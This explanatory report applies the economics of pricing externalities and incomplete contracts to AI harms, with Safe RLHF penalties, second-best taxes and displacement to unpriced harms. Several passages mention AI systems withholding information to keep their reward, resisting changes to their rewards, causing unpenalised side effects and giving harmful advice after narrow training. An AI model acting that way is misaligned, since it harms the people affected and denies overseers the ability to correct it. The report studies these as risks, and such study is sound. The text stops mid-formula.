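# Pricing known harms and the catastrophic actions left unpriced

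## What it means to put a price on harm

An externality is a cost that an action imposes on people who had no part in choosing it. The owner of a coal-burning factory, for example, pays for wages and fuel but not for washing the soot off the neighbours' windows. The standard remedy in economics is to charge whoever causes the harm, so that they count it among their other costs. Governments do this with taxes and courts do it with damages. Some AI researchers do something very similar when they train language models.

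In this report, a "price" is any charge that rises with a harm: a tax, a damages award, an insurance premium, or a penalty in the objective that an AI system learns to satisfy. An optimiser is an agent, either a firm or an AI system, that searches its options for the one that scores highest on its objective. How far such charges can restrain an optimiser is an open question, and the hard case is a catastrophic action that nobody thought to charge for.

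### Pigou's tax

The remedy goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, who collected examples in *The Economics of Welfare* of businesses that do "uncharged disservices" to third parties. They include factory smoke, rabbits from a game preserve overrunning the farm next door, and motor cars wearing out the roads. A better contract between buyer and seller can't fix these harms, because the injured people aren't party to the contract. Pigou proposed that the state tax such activities and subsidise those that benefit third parties, such as scientific research.

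In its modern form, the rule sets the tax equal to the marginal damage, which is the harm done by one more unit of the activity. Suppose a factory can make up to five batches of paint a day. The first batch earns $10, the next $8, then $6, $4 and $2, and the smoke from each batch does $5 of damage to the neighbours. With no tax, the factory makes all five batches and earns $30, the neighbours lose $25, and the town is $5 better off. With a tax of $5 a batch, the factory stops at three because the fourth would earn $4 and incur $5 in tax. Those three batches earn $24 before tax and do $15 of damage, so the town is $9 better off, the most it can gain from any number of batches. The tax doesn't change this total because it only moves money from the factory to the treasury. The rule deliberately allows the remaining $15 of damage because the three batches earn more than that.

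The effect of a tax depends heavily on exactly what is taxed. Suppose the factory can buy a filter that costs $2 a batch and cuts the damage from $5 to $1. If the tax is on the damage, the factory buys the filter, makes four batches, and the town ends up $16 ahead. If the tax is on batches of paint, the filter saves the factory nothing, so it won't buy one.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) objects that economists had been too quick to ask how to restrain the party causing the harm. Stopping a rancher's cattle from trampling a farmer's crops harms the rancher, so the question is which harm is worse. In Coase's example, a third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, that $3 is a cost of keeping the steer. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The herd is the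 same size either way. Economists call such private deals Coasean bargaining. The result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, and it costs a lot when a whole town breathes the same smoke.

### Three forms of the same charge

A Pigouvian tax requires the state to estimate the harm in advance. Under liability, a court makes the injurer pay after the harm has happened and somebody has sued. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares the two in a small mathematical model. To tax an oil tanker correctly, the state would have to know the strength of its hull and how much fishing and tourism a spill would ruin. To impose liability, it only has to measure the spill. Liability also rewards precautions, such as crew training, that a tax on tonnage would not.

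Some injurers are never sued, so under liability an injurer expects to pay only the harm multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. In the paint factory, the filter prevents $4 of damage per batch and costs $2, so liability gives the factory a reason to buy it only if suits follow more than half the time. Below that, a $5 tax on each batch does better, even though it doesn't lead the factory to buy the filter. Shavell proves that a threshold of this kind always exists in the model, and concludes that injurers who lose in court should pay in full, with a tax covering only the part of the expected harm that escapes suit. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem* (Shavell, 2011) points out that, in practice, corrective taxes apply mainly to pollution. Liability handles most other harms, though it works less well when the harm exceeds the defendant's assets.

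A price on harm inside an AI system looks different but has the same structure. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model, Alpaca-7B, with two scorers. A reward model estimated how helpful people would find an answer, and a cost model estimated how harmful they would find it. Training then pushed the chat model towards answers that scored high on helpfulness minus λ times harm, where λ (lambda) is the amount of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm. Crowdworkers labelled answers for the cost model by checking them against 14 predefined categories of harm, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. After three rounds, human evaluators found the chat model both more helpful and less harmful. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*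 (2026) still uses this formula, training a language model on reward minus a multiplier times cost.

Pigou's tax equals the damage. Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on average harm and let λ adjust until the model met it, without estimating the damage in money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ grows when the system exceeds its cost budget, so unsafe behaviour draws a stronger penalty. This resembles a cap on emissions with tradable permits, where the government sets the quantity and trading determines the price. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed λ and applies the penalty only when expected harm passes a threshold. In both designs the limit applies to an average. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every answer be harmless, but found that hard to guarantee and settled for limiting the average, which a model can satisfy while still producing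 a very bad answer on rare occasions.

All of these fit one formula. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

benefit(*a*) − [*p*₁ × *h*₁(*a*) + *p*₂ × *h*₂(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ × *h*ₙ(*a*)]

where each *h* is the quantity of one listed harm (a harm that the scheme names and charges for) and each *p* is its price. Under a tax, *p* is the tax rate. Under liability it is the damages per unit of harm times the chance of having to pay them. In Safe RLHF there is a single price, λ, on a combined score. An unlisted harm, one that the scheme doesn't charge for, has no term in the formula, which is the same as having a price of zero. If two actions differ only in how much unlisted harm they do, the agent has no reason to prefer either.

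Unlike a tax on kilowatt-hours, which applies only to electricity, a cost model learns from examples. In practice, it may well penalize a harmful answer that fits none of the 14 categories but resembles answers that do.

### The company and the system

The formula describes two optimisers that are easy to confuse. An AI company weighs taxes and lawsuits against revenue, while an AI system is produced by training that weighs penalties against reward. The same arithmetic applies to both, and so does anything that follows from it alone, including the zero price on unlisted harms.

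Charging a company for harm differs in many other ways from penalising a system in training. A company pays in real money and can go bankrupt, which limits how much it can lose, whereas a training penalty is only a number that a designer can make as large as they like. But training can only penalise behaviour that occurs during training, and nobody can let a system cause a real catastrophe in order to penalise it.

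The motives differ as well. A company wants profit before anyone taxes it, and the tax works on that motive. An AI system's designer writes both the benefit and the penalty, and training turns them into learned dispositions. No one subtracts λ times the harm once the system is in use, so whether it still behaves as if the penalty applied is an empirical question.

A company's employees and directors face criminal law and have reputations and consciences, and these can stop the company from doing something monstrous that carries no price. An AI system has whatever restraint its training gave it. Because the formula leaves out the human restraints on firms, there is reason for caution in using the record of regulated firms to forecast how AI systems will behave. Firms can also lobby over what goes on the list of priced harms or move to another country, which a system in training cannot do.

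The two optimisers are connected because a company that must pay for a harm has a reason to penalise that harm when it trains its models. If the law puts no price on a harm, the company lacks that particular reason and may leave the harm out of the training objective.

### Proposals to price AI harms

Most current proposals concern companies, and most of these would charge for resources. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) surveys taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the computation a company uses, along with a "token tax" on the units of text that AI services sell.

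*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, July 2026) is the broadest treatment. It gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by pricing it, to compensate the people harmed, and to fund regulators. It covers eight kinds of harm, from higher water and electricity bills to cyberattacks, and works out detailed tax designs for data centres and lost jobs. The effect of a tax depends heavily on what is taxed. A tax on tokens would miss the training of new models, which happens before there are any tokens to sell. A tax on purchased computing time would give large firms a reason to build their own data centres. A tax on electricity and water at the site would cover both training and firms' own data centres, but the data-centre operator would pay it, and the operator may not be the company building the AI.

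Faivre and Cen's paper runs to nearly thirty pages but gives catastrophic risk only one paragraph, one row of a table and a short passage on remedies. They accept that the risk is an externality. AI firms take the gains from building frontier models, while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk of disaster. But they call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative", which leaves no basis for setting a tax rate. They suggest a tax on unusually high profits, and acknowledge that such taxes "do not price particular externalities at the margin". A firm that tested its model for months would owe the same tax on the same profit as a firm that skipped the tests. The tax could raise money for oversight, which may be worth having, but it wouldn't make dangerous choices more expensive than safe ones.

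Other proposals try to price the risk more directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the build-up of unverified AI behaviour as an unpriced externality. It proposes that operators of highly autonomous commercial agents post financial guarantees in proportion to the harm the agents could do, but concedes that private capital may be unable to insure the system-wide effects. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) goes furthest, proposing a tax on AI systems according to how badly they align the future with the will of humanity. Such a tax would not require a list of harms, but someone would have to measure that alignment reliably enough to calculate the amount due.

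Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes how harms could be priced without a tax authority. It starts from the point that private deals over externalities usually fail because finding the affected people, negotiating and enforcing the deal cost too much. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to make these costs low. Suppose a child on a street has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for diesel fumes, and an approaching delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay the "clean air fee" or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, every agent on the street drops its price. Homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the least they would accept, and their agents could combine these into one joint offer.

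This has an advantage over a tax because no official has to list the harms. Each person's agent charges for whatever that person minds. But someone still has to notice a harm before an agent can price it, and the payment system has to be hard to cheat. In a reply on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, one reader worried that people with more powerful agents would cheat the system.

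Krier does not extend the scheme to catastrophic threats. Someone who intends to release a pathogen isn't a market participant, and a technology that let one person threaten civilisation would be "not an externality to be bargained over". Krier would have the state prohibit such actions outright. A later proposal that Krier co-wrote, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also doesn't rely on prices alone. It would have AI agents trade with one another inside markets walled off from the open internet and from real financial systems. Market design would be one of four layers of defence, and humans would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside.

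### What prices do well, and the worry about them

The best argument for pricing harm is that the regulator doesn't have to give detailed orders. A regulator who requires filters has to know that filters exist, what they cost, and which factories should have them, but one who charges for smoke can leave the factories to work this out, because they now have a reason to. In Coase's example, four steers would destroy $10 of crops a year and a fence costs $9, so a rancher who is liable for the damage builds the fence without being told to, or uses dogs or herdsmen if they cost less. A better optimiser finds cheaper ways to reduce the harm, which helps the regulator. Pricing is useful for AI because, as Faivre and Cen note, a tax can change incentives without the government having to settle contested technical definitions or dictate how to build a model.

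The same cleverness is also a worry, because an optimiser looking for the best score after charges can either do less harm or do harm that carries no charge. If piping waste into a river costs less than the filter, and nobody charges for the river, the factory will use the river. A regulator can check a short list of options for uncharged harms. A very capable company or AI system has far more options than anyone can check, and some may do damage on a scale that no one would accept at any price. Those actions are also the least likely to carry a charge, since nobody has seen them happen.

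## Why no list of harms is complete

Economists and lawyers have met the same problem in ordinary contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do, and what each side gets, in every situation that could arise. Almost no real contract does this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends the seller to have to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't state these exceptions. A contract that leaves out such cases is called incomplete. A list of priced harms also has gaps, and the harms it omits have no price.

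### Where the gaps come from

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, collected the reasons earlier researchers had given for gaps in contracts. The most familiar is that people can't think of everything. A harm that nobody imagined is left off the price list, so the optimiser incurs no penalty for causing it. Thinking harder helps, though probably least with a new technology, which has no record of past accidents to learn from.

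Drafting also costs money, so parties to a contract often leave out a situation they could have foreseen when working out the right term would cost more in lawyers' time than the term is worth. An official drawing up a list of harms faces the same choice and will naturally start with the harms that turn up every week. Catastrophes come last, even though their size might justify a great deal of drafting.

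Some gaps concern things everyone knows about. A court can enforce a contract term only if it can check the facts, so the parties leave out whatever they couldn't prove. If engineers at an AI company are afraid to report bad test results, the whole industry may know it, and a regulator may agree that it makes an accident more likely, but nobody can tax their fear without a way to measure it. The equivalent for an AI system is a goal that its designers understand well but don't know how to train into it.

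A list of harms can fail because of its wording, even when the facts are easy to check. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) models a buyer who wants an improved widget and a seller who may be able to find a loophole by making a different widget that also fits the contract's description. Similarly, a listed harm can go uncharged if the optimiser finds a version of it that the wording doesn't cover.

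People also leave gaps on purpose, sometimes because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a better-informed court decide. Governments often add a pollutant to a list of harms after doctors have seen what it does. This is a sensible way to deal with harms that start small and recur, but it relies on people surviving the first case and learning from it. AI designers who release a system and correct its reward afterwards rely on this too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask how much risk designers take by releasing a system when waiting could give them better information.

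Finally, someone who knows of a situation the deal doesn't cover may keep quiet because raising it would reveal something that makes the deal worth less to them. A company that discovers a new way for its product to do damage has the same reason to leave it off the list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this carries over less obviously to AI, since designers don't negotiate the reward with their systems. But they describe a future case in which a system expects humans to rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the old one.

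Better drafting would shrink only some of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in an AI system's reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and that designers should plan for them.

### Who decides when the terms run out

If gaps are unavoidable, someone has to decide what happens in them. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When listing every specific right would cost too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, and the paper defines ownership as that purchase.

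Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The contract sets the quantity, quality and price, but coal has many possible impurities, and nobody foresaw that ash would be the one that mattered. Suppose low-ash coal costs the mine $2 million a year more to dig and saves the plant $5 million. The mine's owner has the right to choose which coal to dig, and can send high-ash coal unless the plant pays for better. If the two split the $3 million gain evenly, the plant pays $3.5 million and ends up $1.5 million ahead. If the plant owned the mine, it would order the low-ash coal, bear the $2 million cost and keep the whole $3 million gain.

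The plant gets low-ash coal either way, just as Coase's rancher keeps the same herd whoever is liable. But ownership changes what the plant does beforehand. Suppose it can make these savings only by building next to the mine, which costs an extra $2 million a year. An independent plant that expects to gain $1.5 million won't build there, but a plant that owns the mine will. Ownership also gives a mine manager who becomes an employee less reason to look for better ways of digging, because the plant's owner can take the gain.

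Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the idea to people who own nothing. They reduce residual control to the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the value, or 80, and doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, and so controls the chef's access to it, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef then expects half the value, or 120, and pays for the training.

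In these examples, everyone affected can take part in the negotiation. When the coal contract turns out not to cover a situation, the mine and the plant can both see the gap and strike a new deal, but the victims of an externality usually can't. A price on harm changes what some of the optimiser's options cost and leaves the decision with the optimiser. In any situation the list misses, the optimiser therefore holds the residual control rights and owes nothing for how it uses them.

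American governments' contracts with private prison companies, for example, cover food, hygiene, health care, work, education and recreation in some detail. Hart and two colleagues argued in 1997 that the contracts had large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff, so a company could save money by hiring unqualified guards who might not know how to handle violence. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid such hiring, but its warden will have less reason to develop good ideas, such as better rehabilitation programmes.

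Hart and his colleagues concluded that private contractors make sense for garbage collection and perhaps for halfway houses, but that the case for them is weak in maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most. The same reasoning suggests charging for harms where the unlisted ones are mild and the optimiser's ingenuity is valuable. Where an unlisted harm could be enormous, it suggests keeping control of the decision, for example through a power to approve actions or shut a system down.

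### What fills the gaps in human contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why most contracts work well enough despite their gaps. They borrow an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot learned its route in an empty room, but now a vase stands in the way. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid by the box will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases either. The mover knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed as well.

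Courts and custom supply implied terms in the mover's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main claim is that human contracts work only because of this outside structure, and that AI systems will need something like it. A system would have to predict what the community around it would condemn, and count that against an action even though its reward omits it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving the system a fixed set of norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend on circumstances. For example, the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred.

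This would come close to putting a price on wrongdoing in general. The claim is encouraging about some catastrophes, because a system that could read human norms at all would hardly need a listed price on mass death to know that people condemn it. It is less reassuring about actions whose danger isn't apparent, because norms grow out of repeated experience and a new route to disaster may consist of steps that nobody has learned to object to. A system could also know what people condemn without caring about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and ostracism seem hard to apply to machines, so their approach would depend mostly on a built-in equivalent of guilt. They argue for all this but offer no experiments.

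Their paper also explores widening the objective. Economists sometimes solve an incentive problem by selling the firm to the employee, who then cares about everything that affects its value. A system that tags photographs could similarly earn reward for the size of the social network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad press, as well as for accurate tags. When Google's software tagged black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures, though no one had included a penalty for it in the objective.

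In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider the same gap in newer systems, agents that shop, trade and bargain for people. They too treat the reward as an unavoidably incomplete contract, and add that modern training makes its effects hard to predict. Such agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The paper cites a language model that researchers trained to write security holes into computer code. After the training, but not before, the model suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin. Even with an excellent list of penalties, a designer could still end up with a system that had learned something else. Hadfield and Koh see the gap between what people want and what an agent chooses as inevitable, but regard the response to it as a design choice. They leave open when an agent should fill a gap by its own judgement and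 when it should defer to a human.

### The argument that foresight doesn't matter

The theory of residual control developed by Grossman, Hart and Moore had no explicit account of why contracts are incomplete, as Klein (2013) notes in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged the theory on this point in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that people who can't describe the future may lose nothing by it, so long as they can foresee their possible payoffs and how likely each one is. The theory already assumes people have this kind of foresight. A power plant that fears losing its profits to the mine must have some idea of how large those profits could be.

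Since the parties care only about payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. In the simplest case, a buyer will need a single item next year, worth a known sum to her, but neither side yet knows what it will be. Their contract can leave the item undescribed and say only that the seller will describe one when the time comes, and that the buyer will either take it at that sum or refuse and pay nothing. The seller then gets paid only for offering the right item, and the two can share the gain through a payment in advance.

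It takes a more elaborate mechanism when one side could gain by lying. Hart gives a simplified version of Maskin and Tirole's solution, in which the mine's payment depends on its cost of digging. Both sides know the cost, but no court can check it. The manager announces a cost, say $60 a ton. The plant can accept this or challenge it, claiming the true cost is $40. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine and is then offered the chance to sell at $50, halfway between the two figures. A manager whose cost is $60 would refuse, because selling would lose $10 a ton, and the plant would pay a large fine for the false accusation. A manager whose cost is $40 would accept, because selling would make $10 a ton. That would expose the lie, and the plant would collect the manager's fine. Since both sides can work this out in advance, the manager tells the truth and the plant doesn't challenge.

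Maskin and Tirole's own version goes further: one party announces every possible action, and the other can win a challenge by naming one that the first party left out. They prove that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe the future can reach the same payoffs as parties who can, a result they call the irrelevance theorem.

Because no list of harmful actions is complete, it is better to charge for outcomes than for named actions. A charge on the total loss that other people suffer covers a chemical leak, a cyberattack and a method of harm nobody has thought of yet. In the formula for an agent facing charges, a single *h* for total harm would replace the long list. Liability already works roughly like this for Shavell's oil tanker. Charging for outcomes is a good answer to much of the worry about unlisted harms, because an optimiser gains nothing by finding an unlisted action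 with the same consequences.

### Where the conditions fail for catastrophes

The answer depends on the theorem's conditions. Maskin acknowledges in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that when those conditions fail, being unable to describe the future can matter.

Both parties must be able to foresee the payoffs. Maskin and Tirole assume that the two sides agree on the odds. They call this a strong assumption but conjecture that the theorem would hold without it. Nobody has well-founded odds for AI catastrophes, which is why Faivre and Cen could find no basis for a tax rate. A government that charges after the event doesn't have to estimate the odds, but the company still needs them to decide how careful to be. Foreseeing the payoffs may also not be enough for an ordinary written contract, which lacks Maskin and Tirole's mechanism. *Unforeseen Contingencies*, a discussion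 paper on sharing risk, models people who can calculate their expected payoffs but can't describe, even approximately, the events their agreement should cover, because the best agreement depends on too many fine details.

Hidden effort causes a further problem. In Maskin and Tirole's example, a widget comes out blue if the worker took trouble over it and red if not. Nobody cares about the colour itself, but parties who foresaw the colours could reward effort directly by agreeing to pay for blue widgets. Otherwise they have to pay by quality, and a careful worker loses money whenever a widget turns out badly by chance.

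Thorough testing of an AI model can be hidden effort of this kind. Like the tax on high profits that Faivre and Cen suggest, a price on outcomes doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones until a disaster happens, so the only incentive it creates to be careful is the charge that follows. To reward the testing itself, somebody has to think of it beforehand and write it into the rules, which brings back the problem of an incomplete list.

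The mechanism also requires everyone to follow it. The parties announce and challenge before anyone acts, and the theorem requires a fallback, such as not trading, that is always available. A company or AI system that does something irreversible and waits to be charged for it has skipped the procedure and left no fallback. The challenger must also know what the options are. A power plant can probably judge what a coal mine is able to do, but a regulator may not recognise which options a much more capable system has left out. And most victims of a catastrophe would never have been parties to the mechanism.

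The last condition, that nobody renegotiates, divides economists most. Under the coal contract, a plant that makes a false accusation owes a large fine to a third party. The plant and the mine would both gain by cancelling the contract and splitting the money saved. If they expect to do that, the fine no longer deters anyone. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either one collect a large penalty by revealing a secret second deal. They also prove that, if the parties dislike risk and fines can be as large as necessary, fines of random size can still work even with renegotiation.

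Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered with a model meant to give their theory the rigorous basis that critics had found missing. In the model, a buyer and a seller will want to trade one special widget out of a large number, and the seller can invest beforehand to make a low production cost more likely. A contract gets them the best possible result if they can commit never to renegotiate, but otherwise even the best contract is hardly better than none. Both results hold whether or not they can describe the widgets in advance. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, similarly found that as the number of possible trades grows, even the best long-term contract does no better than one that leaves the trade open.

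In the Hart and Moore model, then, commitment matters rather than foresight, which concedes a good deal to Maskin and Tirole. Hart later admitted to being uncomfortable with the assumptions this defence needs: that both parties are indifferent to risk, that they can't involve a third party, and that they can always renegotiate. Hart now prefers to argue that people aren't fully rational, because eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper there was no known case of anyone using their mechanism. Maskin and Tirole offered the mechanism as a test of what fully rational parties could achieve, and never claimed that anyone would use it. They accept that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in practice.

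A government that prices catastrophes seems likely to struggle to commit to its penalties. It can threaten to bankrupt a leading AI company after a disaster, but if hospitals and banks depend on the company's systems by then, officials may prefer a settlement, and the company can expect this. Commitment is much easier in training, where the designer's rule sets the penalty and the system can't bargain over it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this advantage may not last. If future systems can resist changes to their rewards, designers who find a gap may have to offer the system something to let them close it.

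## How a price on one harm moves an optimiser to another

Suppose an agent can do a job in three ways. Method A earns $100 and does $40 of listed harm. Method B earns $90 and does $400 of unlisted harm. Method C earns $70 and harms nobody.

| Method | Earnings | Harm to others | Agent's score, no price | Agent's score, listed harm priced in full | Earnings minus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
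| A | $100 | $40, listed | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| B | $90 | $400, unlisted | 90 | 90 | −310 |
| C | $70 | none | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With no price, the agent picks A. If it has to pay the full $40 of damage, A is worth only $60 to it. If it hasn't found B, it then switches to C, and everyone together is $10 better off than under A. If it has found B, it switches to B, and everyone together is $370 worse off than under A.

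The agent could have used B all along, but A paid better until the charge removed that advantage. A higher charge on A doesn't help, since B does none of the listed harm. A lower charge can be worse than the full amount. Between $10 and $30, A still beats C but no longer beats B, so the charge can only cause the bad switch, from A to B.

With a gain of $10 and a loss of $370, the full charge is worth having on average only if the chance that the agent has found B is below 10 in 380, or about 2.6%. That chance depends on how widely the agent searches. Whether the charge is worth having also depends on how bad B is. If B did $15 of unlisted harm instead of $400, it would leave everyone with $75, and the switch from A to B would be an improvement. So an optimiser's move to an uncharged harm doesn't always mean that the price has failed.

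### The displacement ratio and the second-best tax

Most firms respond to a charge gradually. The displacement ratio, *k*, is the number of units of unlisted harm an agent adds for each unit of listed harm it removes. If a unit of listed harm does damage *D* and a unit of unlisted harm does damage *U*, removing one unit of listed harm prevents *D* of damage and adds *k* × *U*. Pricing therefore raises total harm when *k* × *U* is greater than *D*.

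The best price follows from this. An agent facing a tax removes listed harm until the next unit would cost more to remove than the tax on it. The regulator wants it to stop where the next unit would cost more to remove than other people would gain, and they gain *D* − *k* × *U*. So the regulator should set

tax = *D* − *k* × *U*

Suppose each unit of a paint factory's smoke does $10 of damage, and the factory can remove four units at a cost of $2, $4, $6 and $8. It washes the smoke with water, which puts one unit of sludge into the river for every two units of smoke removed, so *k* is one half. Each unit of sludge does another $10 of damage, which nobody charges for. With a smoke tax of $10, the factory removes all four units. It spends $20, the neighbours gain $40, people downstream lose $20, and the town as a whole gains nothing. The formula gives a tax of $5. The factory then removes two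 units for $6, other people gain $10 on balance, and the town is $4 ahead. If each unit of sludge did $20 of damage, the best tax would be zero. If it did more, the formula would give a negative tax, which means paying the factory to keep smoking, though charging for the sludge would be better.

The formula works for small steps at a constant *k*. It can't be used to set the charge in the three-method example, where the agent jumps from one method to another and a single jump adds $10 of unlisted harm for each $1 of listed harm it removes.

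Climate economists call the same ratio the carbon leakage rate. When one country prices carbon, its factories lose sales to factories abroad, and emissions there rise. Ritz (2021), in *Global carbon price asymmetry*, defines the leakage rate as the rise abroad divided by the fall at home. Above 100%, the price raises total emissions, and therefore total damage, since a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. This can happen when the foreign factories are much dirtier. Even at a leakage rate below 100%, the best price can be zero, because an industry with few competitors already overcharges its customers and a carbon price makes them pay more. In one of Ritz's examples, each country has three firms and a ton of carbon does 50 of damage. The cleaner country has a leakage rate of 95%, and its best price is zero. The dirtier country's best price is about 73, more than the damage,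 because the sales it loses go to cleaner firms. Ritz warns against reading too much into a very simple model. In the same model, a single price covering both countries always cuts total emissions.

### The general theory of second best

The reduced tax is an example of a result that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An economy reaches its best outcome only if many conditions hold at once, such as every price equalling the full cost of what it buys. They showed that if one condition can't hold, satisfying the others is in general no longer desirable. For a regulator, one condition fails because the price on the unlisted harm is stuck at zero. Taxing the listed harm at exactly the damage it does was right only on the assumption that every other harm was correctly priced.

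Gradoz (2025) retells Lancaster's example of three industries in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. One is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly that the government regulates. The textbook rule is that the regulated firm should charge what its last unit cost to make, but the best price is generally higher.

In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls an example in which a fixed duty on one import can call for either a subsidy or a duty on another. A country makes one good at home and imports two others, say tea and sugar, and it can't alter the duty on sugar. That duty leads people to buy too little sugar and too much of the home-made good. The best duty on tea depends on whether people consume it with the other goods or instead of them. If tea goes with sugar, the country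 should subsidise tea to raise sugar sales. If tea replaces both other goods, its duty should be lower than sugar's. If people have tea with the home-made good, its duty should be higher than sugar's.

Critics replied that the problem disappears when two parts of an economy have no effect on each other (*k* is zero in the formula). Lipsey accepted this but knew of few, if any, cases where anyone had demonstrated such a separation.

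A regulator who doesn't know what the unlisted harms are can hardly know *k*. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers this ignorant should stick to the textbook price. The right price might lie above or below it, and because each further step from the right price does more harm than the last, a step in the wrong direction loses more than a step in the right direction gains. Lipsey answered in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) that the same reasoning applies to whatever price is already in force. A regulator who starts with no price, and can't tell which way to go, would leave it at zero. Lipsey also calculated that in an economy with three equally important goods, where one carries a 100% tax that nobody can remove, following the textbook rule and abolishing a tax of up to 61% on a second good makes people worse off.

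The disagreement over how to price a harm is about the average of *k* × *U* over all possible outcomes, which the regulator should subtract from *D*. A regulator who thinks the unlisted harm is as likely to fall as to rise, and by as much, should charge the full damage, as Ng says. But if the agent might find something like method B, the average can be large even when the chance of that is small.

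### When harms fall together

Many harms have a common cause. A power station that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide and less soot, so if only carbon is priced, *k* is negative. Subtracting a negative number raises the tax. If removing a unit of the factory's smoke also removed half a unit of another poison that does $10 of harm per unit, the best tax on smoke would be $15, because each unit removed would prevent $10 of harm from smoke and $5 from the other poison.

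The adjustment can be large. Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests*, calculated what the twenty countries with the highest emissions would gain from pricing carbon if they ignored the climate. The average country could justify a price of $57.50 per ton in 2010, mostly because cleaner air would improve people's health. The figure varied a great deal between countries, partly with the number of people breathing the pollution. Parry and colleagues note that the argument depends on governments being unlikely to price the other harms directly. If soot had its own correct price, the carbon price would no longer need to account for the harm soot does.

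Raising the price on one harm because another falls with it is an indirect remedy. *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Sheshinski and Green, 1976) studies such remedies generally. Pigou's direct tax is the right one when people's use of one good doesn't affect their use of others. When goods are substitutes or complements, a government can also act on a harm through the markets for related goods. For example, a town that can't measure the sludge in its river may be able to tax the pipes that discharge it. Sometimes the best policy acts only through these related markets.

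Indirect remedies can prevent a harm that nobody has listed. In the three-method example, a payment of $31 for using C, with no charge on A, makes C worth $101 to the agent, more than either A or B. The regulator doesn't have to know that B exists, because an agent that chose A when nothing had a price can't have known of any method that earned more than $100. But the payment costs public money, attracts more firms into the business, and stops working if the agent discovers a method that earns more than $101. Someone also has to be sure that C is harmless.

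### Why weak incentives can be best

Employers face the same problem with rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

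In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and thinking skills, which nothing measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α (alpha), for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ [1 + *r*σ² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

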